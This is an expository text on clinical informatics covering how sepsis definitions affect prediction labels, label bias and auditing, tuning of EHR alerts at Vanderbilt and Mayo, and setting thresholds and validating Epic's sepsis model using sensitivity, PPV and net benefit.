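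Sepsis-3 is an international consensus from 2016 that defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a faulty response to infection. *Application of the Sepsis-3 criteria to describe sepsis epidemiology* (2024) explains how to compute whether a patient meets this definition. The patient must have a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a score of organ function. A common sign of suspicion is that clinicians took samples for culture and gave antibiotics within a certain period. The label therefore depends partly on clinicians' decisions. Patients whose infection nobody suspected are labeled as not having sepsis, although they may have the most to gain from an early warning.

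Researchers also compute Sepsis-3 in different ways. Lichtner (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, used intensive care data from Berlin that did not include cultures, and counted an infection as suspected if the patient received antibiotics for at least three days. Read literally, this rule leaves out a patient who dies on the second day. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) reviewed 34 studies, 32 of which used Sepsis-3, and found that the reported share of patients with sepsis ranged from 0.15 percent to 50 percent. Part of that range comes from differences in the patients, but the range is still a reason to check exactly how each model defines sepsis before comparing two models.

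American hospitals also use SEP-1, Medicare's definition for reporting the quality of care, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis across the population. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment, and its criteria for heart and lung failure also depend on treatment. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* (2025) notes that this reliance on treatment biases the count toward patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment and have access to intensive care.

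Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied these definitions to 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3 identified 5,832 cases, the Adult Sepsis Event 3,881 and SEP-1 2,366. Among the 135,163 visits that ended in the emergency department without a hospital admission, the counts were 374, 6 and 44 respectively. The AUROC of one version of the widely used Epic sepsis model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. The median onset of sepsis was 1.7 hours after arrival under the Adult Sepsis Event and 5.8 hours under SEP-1, so an alert at three hours could be late by one definition and early by the other.

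An early-warning system should ideally find patients who would do better with faster treatment, but none of these definitions measures that. Sepsis-3 includes more patients with brief illnesses, at the risk of prompting unnecessary treatment. The Adult Sepsis Event is more specific but misses people who needed only a short course of antibiotics. A hospital may prefer SEP-1 because regulators judge hospitals by it, though adopting a measure can distort care. A sensible approach is to choose the definition based on what staff will do with the alert, test the model against the other definitions, and ask doctors to review charts where the definitions disagree.

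### Who could have caught the cost problem

A primary care doctor might know that a patient misses appointments for lack of a car, and think that the patient's score looks too low. But the doctor can't see how sick other patients with the same score are, and the hospital did not ask doctors about anyone below the 55th percentile.

In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, doctors' case review corrected little of the bias, although administrative rules also affected who enrolled. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black. Enrolling patients at random from each score level, at the same rates, would have given 18.3 percent, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 percent.

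A data scientist who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found that the algorithm worked well for both groups. They would have found the problem only by questioning the label. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that data scientists don't always do this. Several of the 15 data scientists interviewed, who worked in health care and education, described firm cutoffs for predictive performance, but participants were often more flexible about whether the label measured the right thing. One replaced a heart outcome with a kidney outcome after finding the heart outcome hard to predict. That project was a demonstration of a method, and the participant said the standard would be stricter for clinical use.

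Another participant abandoned a model for celiac disease that had good accuracy, because only patients who already looked sick to their doctors had test results, and the model was supposed to screen everyone at a general clinic. All 15 participants had training or work experience in their field, so this is modest evidence that knowing the domain helps a data scientist notice a bad label. It doesn't show that the data scientist has to be a clinician.

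Somebody trained in both fields was well placed to see the problem. The algorithm predicted spending, and researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists, ethics teams and clinicians each lacked some of the knowledge needed to see it. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the failure, without direct evidence of what those people knew.

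The outside researchers who found the problem came from public health, medicine and economics. Obermeyer had posts in both a school of public health and a department of emergency medicine. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and data on patients' later health. Outsiders can rarely get all of this for a commercial product. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

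The researchers needed access to data, but access wasn't enough. The manufacturer had data on far more patients and confirmed the problem only after the researchers pointed it out. Someone also had to think of comparing the health of patients with equal scores, and have the time and independence to do it. The case supports combining medical and technical knowledge, but it is weak evidence for the value of clinical informaticists. Health systems across the country used similar tools, and many of them presumably had informaticists on staff. An informaticist whose job is to keep a program running may never get around to questioning what it predicts.

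A data scientist and a subject expert can also combine their knowledge. One data scientist in Guerdan and colleagues' study worked with a veterinarian to define animal diseases in clinic records. They looked for animals that the current definition misclassified, then revised it, and repeated this 20 to 30 times. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this kind of collaboration. Data scientists used it to try different labels and patient groups for a model of hospital readmission, and pharmacy experts criticized the results. This approach depends on the expert having enough time, as it did for MYCIN's knowledge engineers.

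### Auditing labels

A label audit checks both how well the model predicts the label and whether the label represents the target. An early version was a single question in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) about whether the prediction target was an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Adebamowo and colleagues offer reviewers a more detailed set of ten prompts, including whether a proxy could reflect access to care instead of illness and whether a negative label could mean that nobody did the test. Such questions are easy to ask, but reviewers need expertise to answer them well, and Adebamowo and colleagues acknowledge that many review bodies lack it.

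Statistical audits can help when there are several labels to choose from. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the care-management problem. AEquity compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions to find the least biased label, using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients (3 percent of the available data). A hospital could run such a check before building a full model, but someone would first have to suggest a better label than cost.

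*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing whether an existing model predicts its intended target significantly better than it predicts an attribute it should not be tracking, such as race. The test needs data on the target itself. If the hospital again uses cost to measure need, the test can miss the original mistake.

Good labels often take a lot of work because doctors have to read charts to produce them. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combines a small number of labeled records with many unlabeled ones to estimate more precisely how a model's performance differs between groups. This method could suit sepsis prediction, since doctors might review a few hundred charts but not 200,000.

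Audits without any trusted labels are less reliable. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for cases where a model's outline of an object in an image differs from the one a person drew. It found signs of labeling errors in a real dataset of skin images. But the method becomes less sensitive when the model learns the labelers' systematic errors. In the equation, if B follows a consistent pattern, the labels alone are not enough to separate it from Y.

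Evidence from outside the original labels can show what those labels miss. Adebamowo and colleagues describe a study by Pierson and colleagues, who trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported. The model's measure of severity accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grades did.

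## Tuning rule-based alerts

An alert that follows a hand-written rule has no label to audit, but the EHR logs each time the alert appears (called a firing) and what the clinician did next. Informaticists use this log to tune alerts already in use, which means adjusting when, where and to whom they appear, or removing them.

### What there is to adjust

A reminder to vaccinate hospital patients against flu can be tuned in several ways. If the trigger is a doctor opening the patient's chart, moving it to the discharge orders changes the timing but not which patients the rule covers. Exclusions turn the reminder off for patients who don't need it, or in places where nobody will give a vaccine, such as operating rooms. The recipient could be a nurse instead of a doctor. The lockout period is how long the reminder stays off after someone responds. The display can be interruptive or passive, and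 a passive alert appears in the chart without requiring a response.

The choice among these settings matters because a longer lockout won't help much if the alert goes to the wrong person. NYU Langone Health in New York has used small randomized trials to compare versions of an alert. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes this method, which comes from software companies. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes a test on a flu vaccination alert. Changing the alert's text made little difference to how often it appeared. The team then removed the button for dismissing it and silenced it in areas where staff perform procedures. The number of alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and clinicians ordered vaccinations at the same rate as before.

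### Clickbusters

In 2020, Vanderbilt's clinical informatics center ran alert tuning as a contest called Clickbusters. McCoy, Russo and colleagues report in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* that the medical center had 419 rule-based alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Of those firings, 42,982 were interruptive. Clinicians accepted 9.1 percent of the interruptive alerts and 1.5 percent of all alerts.

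The organizers recruited volunteers, mainly from Vanderbilt's physician builders. Most of the builders had not used the alert-building tools since their training, so the organizers made a refresher video for each step. Eight people took part from March to May 2020, and 20 from June to September. They included physicians, nurses and pharmacists, according to VUMC, as the medical center calls itself. Each participant chose one or more alerts and worked through ten steps:

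1. Read the alert's logic and see how it looks on the screen.
2. Check how often it fires, who receives it and how often they accept it.
3. Look up its history, including who built it and why.
4. See it as users do, by reviewing a sample of firings, reading the comments people left when overriding it, and writing to those who receive it most.
5. Review the clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all and, if so, how to improve it.
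7. Discuss the changes with clinical and informatics leaders.
8. Make the changes in a development copy of the EHR.
9. Test the alert, including on special cases, and release it.
10. Monitor the results and share them.

The procedure combines the views of specialists and users. For an alert about breast cancer screening, for example, a participant should consult both a specialist, such as a breast surgeon, and the primary care doctors who usually order the screening.

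To help participants choose, the organizers sorted the alerts into 141 groups and gave each group a burden score:

burden = total firings + 10 × interruptive overrides

The score is an alert's firings plus ten times its interruptive overrides, which are dismissed pop-ups. The flu vaccination alerts had 39,740 firings and 6,681 interruptive overrides, so they scored 39,740 + 66,810 = 106,550, the 11th highest. An alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, scored 518 + 3,880 = 4,398 and ranked 58th. A dismissed pop-up counts eleven times as much as a passive alert because it is both a firing and an override. The factor of ten is a judgment about how much more attention a pop-up takes. The score doesn't measure an alert's benefits, so it can help decide which alerts to review but not which to remove.

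The organizers converted the burden scores into ranks from 1 to 10 and ranked the groups' complexity the same way. They added the two ranks and multiplied the sum by the participant's score for the work, which had a maximum of 15 points: 4 for analysis, 2 for design, 4 for building and 5 for evaluation. The winner got a "golden mouse" trophy and a $250 gift card. A smaller prize went to whoever removed the most clicks. If that had been the only prize, participants would have had a reason to switch off useful alerts.

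The participants reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. One prize-winning change made the alert about live vaccines for immunosuppressed patients more readable and accurate. Vanderbilt later used that alert as one of the seven in *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*. Another prize-winning change replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker next to the blood pressure reading.

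Weekly firings fell by 71,227, which McCoy and colleagues report as 15.43 percent. They added the reductions from the two rounds, 10.38 and 5.05 percent, which had different starting points. The total reduction was 14.6 percent of the original 488,425 firings. A single unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of the firings removed, and without it the reduction would have been about 6 percent. At least 28,000 of the firings removed must have been passive alerts, which take less attention, because the hospital had only 42,982 interruptive firings a week to begin with. VUMC incorrectly describes all 71,227 as interruptive.

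The contest also coincided with the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how often many alerts fired. To correct for this, the researchers looked at alerts that nobody had modified. If those fired 20 percent less often, the researchers counted only 80 percent of the drop in the modified alerts. The correction works for an alert that someone switched off, but it overstates the effect of changing an alert that stayed on. Suppose a changed alert went from 1,000 firings to 600. The method attributes 320 fewer firings to the change, but the alert would have fallen to 800 anyway, so the change removed only 200. Most of the first round's reduction came from an alert that someone switched off, so the error in that round is probably small.

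Five of the 24 participants were not certified builders, including the primary care physician behind that biggest reduction. Informatics staff made the changes that non-builders suggested. A clinician can therefore find a bad alert without knowing how to build one, if someone else supplies the data and does the technical work. Here, a team of informaticists spent about 120 hours preparing the training materials, data and rankings. Some participants then needed as little as two hours, and others 20 or more.

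### Eleven alerts at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic has a much larger collection of alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts that appeared in its hospitals from January to June 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. Eleven alerts caused nearly half of all the overrides. Three of these rose sharply during the period, and the other eight were stable.

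The researchers showed the alerts to a panel of more than thirty people, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists, analysts and informaticists. The panel explained why each of the eight stable alerts led to so many overrides.

| Alert | Overrides in six months | Override rate | Panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified | 299,523 | 99% | Fires if a doctor starts the check before the pharmacist has finished |
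| Emergency department not on treatment team | 165,428 | 97% | Fires by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record |
| Suicidal thoughts (for nurses) | 138,720 | 98% | Uses old diagnoses such as depression, not the reason for admission, and offers no action |
| Incomplete blood transfusion record | 112,975 | 96% | Regulatory; staff can't complete the record during the visit that triggers the alert |
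| Early screening for discharge | 103,807 | 86% | Regulatory; has to interrupt staff before discharge |
| Allergies not verified | 99,166 | 98% | Fires if a doctor opens the allergy section before the nurse or pharmacist has finished |
| Nutrition screening | 85,785 | 86% | Regulatory |
| Discharge planning assessment | 46,663 | 86% | Regulatory; has to appear at discharge |

Most of the alerts that Al Wahsh and colleagues call "malfunctioning" seem to have worked as designed. Rules that silently stop working are a separate problem. The medication and allergy alerts have a sensible purpose and mostly need better timing or a different recipient, so deleting them would be a cruder solution.

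Four of the eight alerts existed for regulatory reasons, and they caused about a third of the group's overrides. An informaticist usually can't remove these alerts, but can ask whether the regulation requires a pop-up or only the documentation it is meant to prompt. Better timing for the transfusion alert would also help with compliance, since nobody can complete the record when the alert appears.

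One of the three alerts with rising overrides warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. The panel did not recognize the alert, so the researchers convened two smaller groups. A technical group checked how the alert was built and found no logical errors or recent changes. A clinical and operational group explained that Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19 and now required masks only around high-risk patients.

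The clinical group also found older problems. Mayo had originally built the alert to help infection control administrators find patients with the wrong precautions, and later changed it to interrupt nurses and other clinicians as well. Bedside nurses at the affected site thought this monitoring wasn't their job, and many of them were new. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently, and only to the administrators. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes another pandemic alert, a pop-up about COVID-19 precautions that a different health system replaced with a passive alternative.

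Neither technical nor clinical staff would easily have solved the problem with the isolation alert alone. The technical group could rule out a coding error but could not explain the increase. The nurses knew why they ignored the alert, but not that it was one of the largest sources of overrides in the system. Both groups included a clinical informatics fellow, who could connect the two. Even so, Al Wahsh and colleagues single out a different role as essential for maintaining alerts: a "CDS champion," a clinician from the affected practice who takes continuing responsibility for an alert. In their view, Mayo lacked clear ownership on the clinical side.

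### What an override means

Research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians become less responsive because they receive too many alerts. Ancker and colleagues tested two versions of this explanation. Clinicians might be overloaded, with too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they might become desensitized as they see the same alert month after month.

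The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six new reminders did not decline steadily over time, unlike acceptance of clinical trial recruitment alerts in an earlier study. The data are observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, the results are a reason to try longer lockouts and fewer repeats before redesigning old alerts to look new.

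Fatigue is only one reason for an override. The alert may be wrong, or it may be right but badly timed. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and being interrupted by a reasonable request to update the patient's resuscitation status. An alert can also be useful without changing what the doctor does, as with the warfarin warning to a doctor who already planned to check the patient's clotting. In the survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55 percent of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts unread, though 76 percent found alerts helpful.

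Researchers review patients' charts to judge whether overrides were appropriate. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care clinicians override about 90 percent of interaction warnings, and that about 84 percent of these overrides seem appropriate. If both figures applied to the same 100 warnings, clinicians would accept 10, rightly dismiss about 76 and wrongly dismiss about 14. Switching the warnings off would spare clinicians the 76 useless interruptions, but it would also remove any chance of getting them to heed the 14 they wrongly dismissed.

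Other evidence suggests that clinicians often dismiss warnings wrongly and that this can be dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden interaction warnings in primary care practices and judged 68.2 percent appropriately overridden. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it may not be typical. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, one study found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For warnings about kidney function, the figures were 30.8 and 0.

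A hospital that tunes its alerts only to raise the acceptance rate could therefore remove some of its most important warnings. At Mayo, nurses overrode the suicide alert 98 percent of the time and the discharge planning alert 86 percent of the time, so the suicide alert would be removed first if acceptance were the only criterion. The panel's explanation suggests that it would be better to correct the diagnoses that trigger the suicide alert and include an action the nurse can take.

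Asking users directly provides more information than their clicks do. *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts*, by Antonescu, Goodman and colleagues, describes a health system that put feedback links in about 400 alerts and received 1,956 responses in roughly six months. Ratings generally ranged from 1.4 to 2.2 out of 5, and 43 percent of responses had no rating. People annoyed by an alert are probably more likely to use the link, so the ratings may be too low. But a sudden increase in responses helped the informatics team find and fix a problem with a new alert soon after its release.

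### Why alerts stay

Hospitals add alerts more easily than they remove them. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including clinicians who receive alerts and staff who build or approve them. The information systems team meets monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance, usually 1 percent or less. It retires zero to two interruptive alerts a month, out of thousands.

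Removing an alert is difficult partly because the team has to go back to the committee that approved it, and the committee is often reluctant to give it up. Committee members also described pressure from safety leaders, who worry that someone will miss something if an alert disappears. The incentives favor keeping alerts, because people may blame the removal if a patient later comes to harm, while keeping an alert takes a few seconds at a time from hundreds of clinicians.

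Alerts are also cheaper than fixing the underlying process. Khan and Schnipper's example is medication reconciliation, in which staff compare a patient's home medications with the hospital's orders. Hiring and training pharmacy technicians could make this more accurate, but a pop-up costs less. Tuning the pop-up doesn't fix the lack of technicians. The alert with the most overrides at Mayo concerned medication reconciliation, and one participant at Vanderbilt made 26 improvements to a single alert about the same task.

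The people interviewed also disagreed about what makes a good alert. The hospital's information systems administration counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information, and one staff member considered 20 percent acceptance "really good." Clinicians cared more about whether the alert told them something relevant. They accepted false alarms for serious dangers but wanted fewer for minor ones. This is a small study at one hospital, and most of the clinicians invited did not respond, so it is better evidence of what kinds of disagreement exist than of how common they are.

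### Effects on patients

Neither the Vanderbilt nor the Mayo program measured patient outcomes or had a control group of similar hospitals or wards. Vanderbilt's tenth step includes monitoring related quality measures, but the published results cover only the alerts. Mayo's researchers reported no figures on the isolation alert after their proposed redesign. *Building the movement*, a web page for a wider Clickbusters campaign, lists studies of whether tuning improves clinical outcomes among the things the campaign hopes to fund.

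Other hospitals have checked whether care got worse when they reduced interruptions. At the University of Iowa, a pop-up warned doctors when at least two of a patient's drugs had been on hold for more than 48 hours. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) compares the six months before and after the hospital replaced the pop-up with a passive alert. Clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305. The median hold went from 81.5 to 85.6 hours, a difference that chance could explain, and reports of related safety problems did not increase. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. Both results suggest that the alerts had little effect. However, neither study was randomized, and studies like these can miss rare harms.

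The strongest evidence for tuning comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Researchers limited drug interaction warnings to high-risk combinations and introduced the new warnings unit by unit in random order. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that the use of high-risk combinations fell by 12 to 14 percent in the trial, which included 9,887 patients. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they used. Four of the nine units had no interaction warnings before the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from adding alerts rather than removing useless ones.

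Interruptive alerts are sometimes useful. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a clinic alert for bacterial sinusitis that first ran silently and then as a pop-up. In this non-randomized comparison, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7 percent to 30 percent, and clinicians typically took seven seconds to respond. By contrast, a trial listed by Stanford Health Care tested pop-ups for five guidelines against unnecessary care and found no detectable change in the overall rate of unwanted orders. An interruption seems more likely to help when the clinician is about to make the relevant decision and has a better option available, but two studies of such different alerts can't establish that.

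Research on prescribing alerts in general is more favorable but has some important weaknesses. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. Of the 13 randomized trials, 8 found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Most of those 56 did not account for seasonal changes, which can easily affect a comparison of the months before and after an alert is introduced.

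Hospitals could test the removal of alerts as carefully as they test new treatments. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* reports a randomized trial of reducing alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. Wards that had used these alarms heavily could reduce them without an unacceptable increase in falls, but the trial did not establish whether eliminating them was safe. These alarms are devices, not EHR rules, but the same method would suit an alert that clinicians nearly always override but a committee is afraid to remove.

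## Setting thresholds and validating purchased models

A predictive model gives every patient a score, whereas a hand-written rule either matches a patient or doesn't. Somebody therefore has to choose the model's threshold, the score at which an alert appears. The Epic sepsis model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for patients in the emergency department or hospital. Its developer, Epic Systems, had about 42 percent of the American acute care market for electronic health records in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. A hospital that buys a model like this has little say over what its developers trained it to predict, but it can choose the threshold, test the model on its own patients (called local validation), or decide not to use it.

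### Counting the alerts

The University of Michigan tested the first version of the model at its own hospital and described the results in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The test covered 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 and used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
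| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who get an alert, which was 843 / 2,552, or 33 percent. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who get no alert, which was 29,775 / 35,903, or 83 percent. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 843 / 6,971, or 12 percent. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

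All three figures change with the threshold, but the AUROC doesn't, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. The AUROC was 0.63 at Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alert. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score in three health systems and found an AUROC of about 0.82 but very low sensitivity.

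PPV also depends on how common the condition is. With the sensitivity and specificity from Michigan, the PPV would be 33 percent on a ward where 20 percent of patients develop sepsis and 4 percent on a ward where 2 percent do. A vendor's PPV from one hospital may therefore be a poor estimate of the PPV at another, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

### When an alert is worth its cost

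Suppose that an alert for a patient with sepsis brings a benefit B, such as earlier treatment, and that a false alarm has a cost C, such as a nurse's time and unnecessary tests. For a patient whose risk of sepsis is p, the expected gain from an alert is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

The expected net benefit of an alert is positive when p, the probability that the alert is true, is greater than C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a true alert and C is the harm of a false alarm. This value is usually called the threshold probability, t. If B is nine times C, t is 1 / (9 + 1), or 10 percent. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either.

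The same reasoning gives a score for a whole set of alerts. With TP true alerts and FP false ones among n patients, the total gain is TP × B − FP × C. Dividing this by n and by B expresses it in true alerts per patient. Since C / B equals t / (1 − t), the result is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

For the Michigan alerts at a t of 10 percent, this comes to

843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 0.10/0.90 = 0.0219 − 0.0177 = +0.004

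That net benefit is equivalent to 4 true alerts per 1,000 hospitalizations with no false alarms. At a t of 15 percent, the second term rises to 0.0281 and the net benefit is −0.006. The alerts therefore do slightly more good than harm if the harm of a false alarm is 11 percent of the benefit of a true alert, but more harm than good if it is 18 percent.

A quick way to tell whether net benefit is positive is to check that t is below the PPV. At Michigan, the PPV was 12.1 percent, so the alerts were better than checking no one for any t below that. Of the patients who did not trigger an alert, 5.4 percent had sepsis, so a hospital with a t below 5.4 percent would do better to check everyone than to rely on these alerts. A threshold of 6 therefore made sense only for a hospital with a t between 5.4 and 12.1 percent.

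Even this calculation favors the model, because it counts every true alert as a full benefit. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics. If the alert helped only those patients, staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each patient who benefited, and t would have to be below 2.6 percent. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since an alert about a patient already on antibiotics might still prompt other care, and might require only a click from the doctor.

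### Whose judgment sets the threshold

A hospital can use its data to measure how many false alarms come with each true alert, but deciding how many are acceptable is a value judgment that depends on what staff do when the alert appears. A two-minute check by a nurse does little harm if the alert is false, but unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. An alert that leads straight to an antibiotic order therefore needs a higher threshold than one that prompts a nurse to check the patient.

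Clinicians have to supply this judgment because they know what an alert would lead them to do and what other work they would delay to do it. An informaticist can ask them how many patients they would be willing to check to find one with sepsis whose treatment would otherwise be late. An answer of ten means a t of 10 percent, and five means 20 percent. It helps to show clinicians what each answer would mean for a typical shift. Patients also have a stake in the answer because missed sepsis and needless treatment both harm them.

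*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each hospital set its threshold by net benefit for the particular use rather than by the vendor's general guidelines. Hospitals can also set performance goals in advance. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department that aimed for 80 percent sensitivity and false alarms in about 7.2 percent of patients without sepsis. An earlier attempt had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The team chose a cutoff of 0.05, which gave 76 percent sensitivity. If the model's probabilities were accurate, then intentionally or not, the cutoff implied that one true alert was worth 19 false alarms.

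A hospital also can't assume that a score is a probability. If its t is 10 percent, it has to use its own records to find the Epic score at which about 10 percent of patients go on to develop sepsis, which may not be 10. PPV can't replace this step because it averages over everyone above the threshold. Patients who scored exactly 6 at Michigan probably had a lower risk than the 12 percent average, so a hospital with a t of 10 percent might have done better with a somewhat higher threshold.

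### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan results. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning a hospital needs to do before going live. In its view, a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net," while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

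Epic was right that different recipients need different thresholds. A false alarm is less disruptive when it goes to a team whose job is to check on patients. But at a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the 67 percent of sepsis cases it missed at 6. When a later study used a threshold several points higher than most customers did, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that a lower one would have produced more timely alerts. Both replies are correct, but changing the threshold only trades false alarms against missed cases. Reducing both requires a model that ranks patients better.

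Karandeep Singh, a physician on the Michigan team, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic and his team defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it. Singh's team excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened, because an alert by then comes too late to help.

### Later tests of the first version

The model did no better in most later tests. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two lowest values came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common. Patel and colleagues combined these results with two studies from Michigan and got an average AUROC of 0.65. They caution that an average is a poor guide to any particular hospital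 when the results vary this much.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's accuracy was 87 percent overall but 53 percent before anyone ordered a blood culture. One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

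Harris Health, the public system in Houston, began using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in December 2022, with Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to its two county emergency departments the following year. They counted an alert as correct if sepsis began within the next six hours. By that measure, sensitivity was 14.7 percent and PPV was 7.6 percent. PPV rose to 31.4 percent when they counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, but that figure includes alerts that appeared after sepsis had begun. About half of the alerts for patients with sepsis were late in this way, and the median warning time was zero.

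The researchers also simulated an alert that fired at random. Its specificity was 95.5 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for the model, and about 98 percent of the patients it did not flag were free of sepsis, the same as for the model. Both measures are high for almost any infrequent alert about a rare condition, so a hospital should be wary of a vendor who leads with them.

When Patel and colleagues' review appeared, Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies examined its first-generation models, and that local validation and customization were consistent with its guidance to customers.

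### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can refit it to their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test, which covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all refitted the model. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that gave 60 percent sensitivity.

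| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

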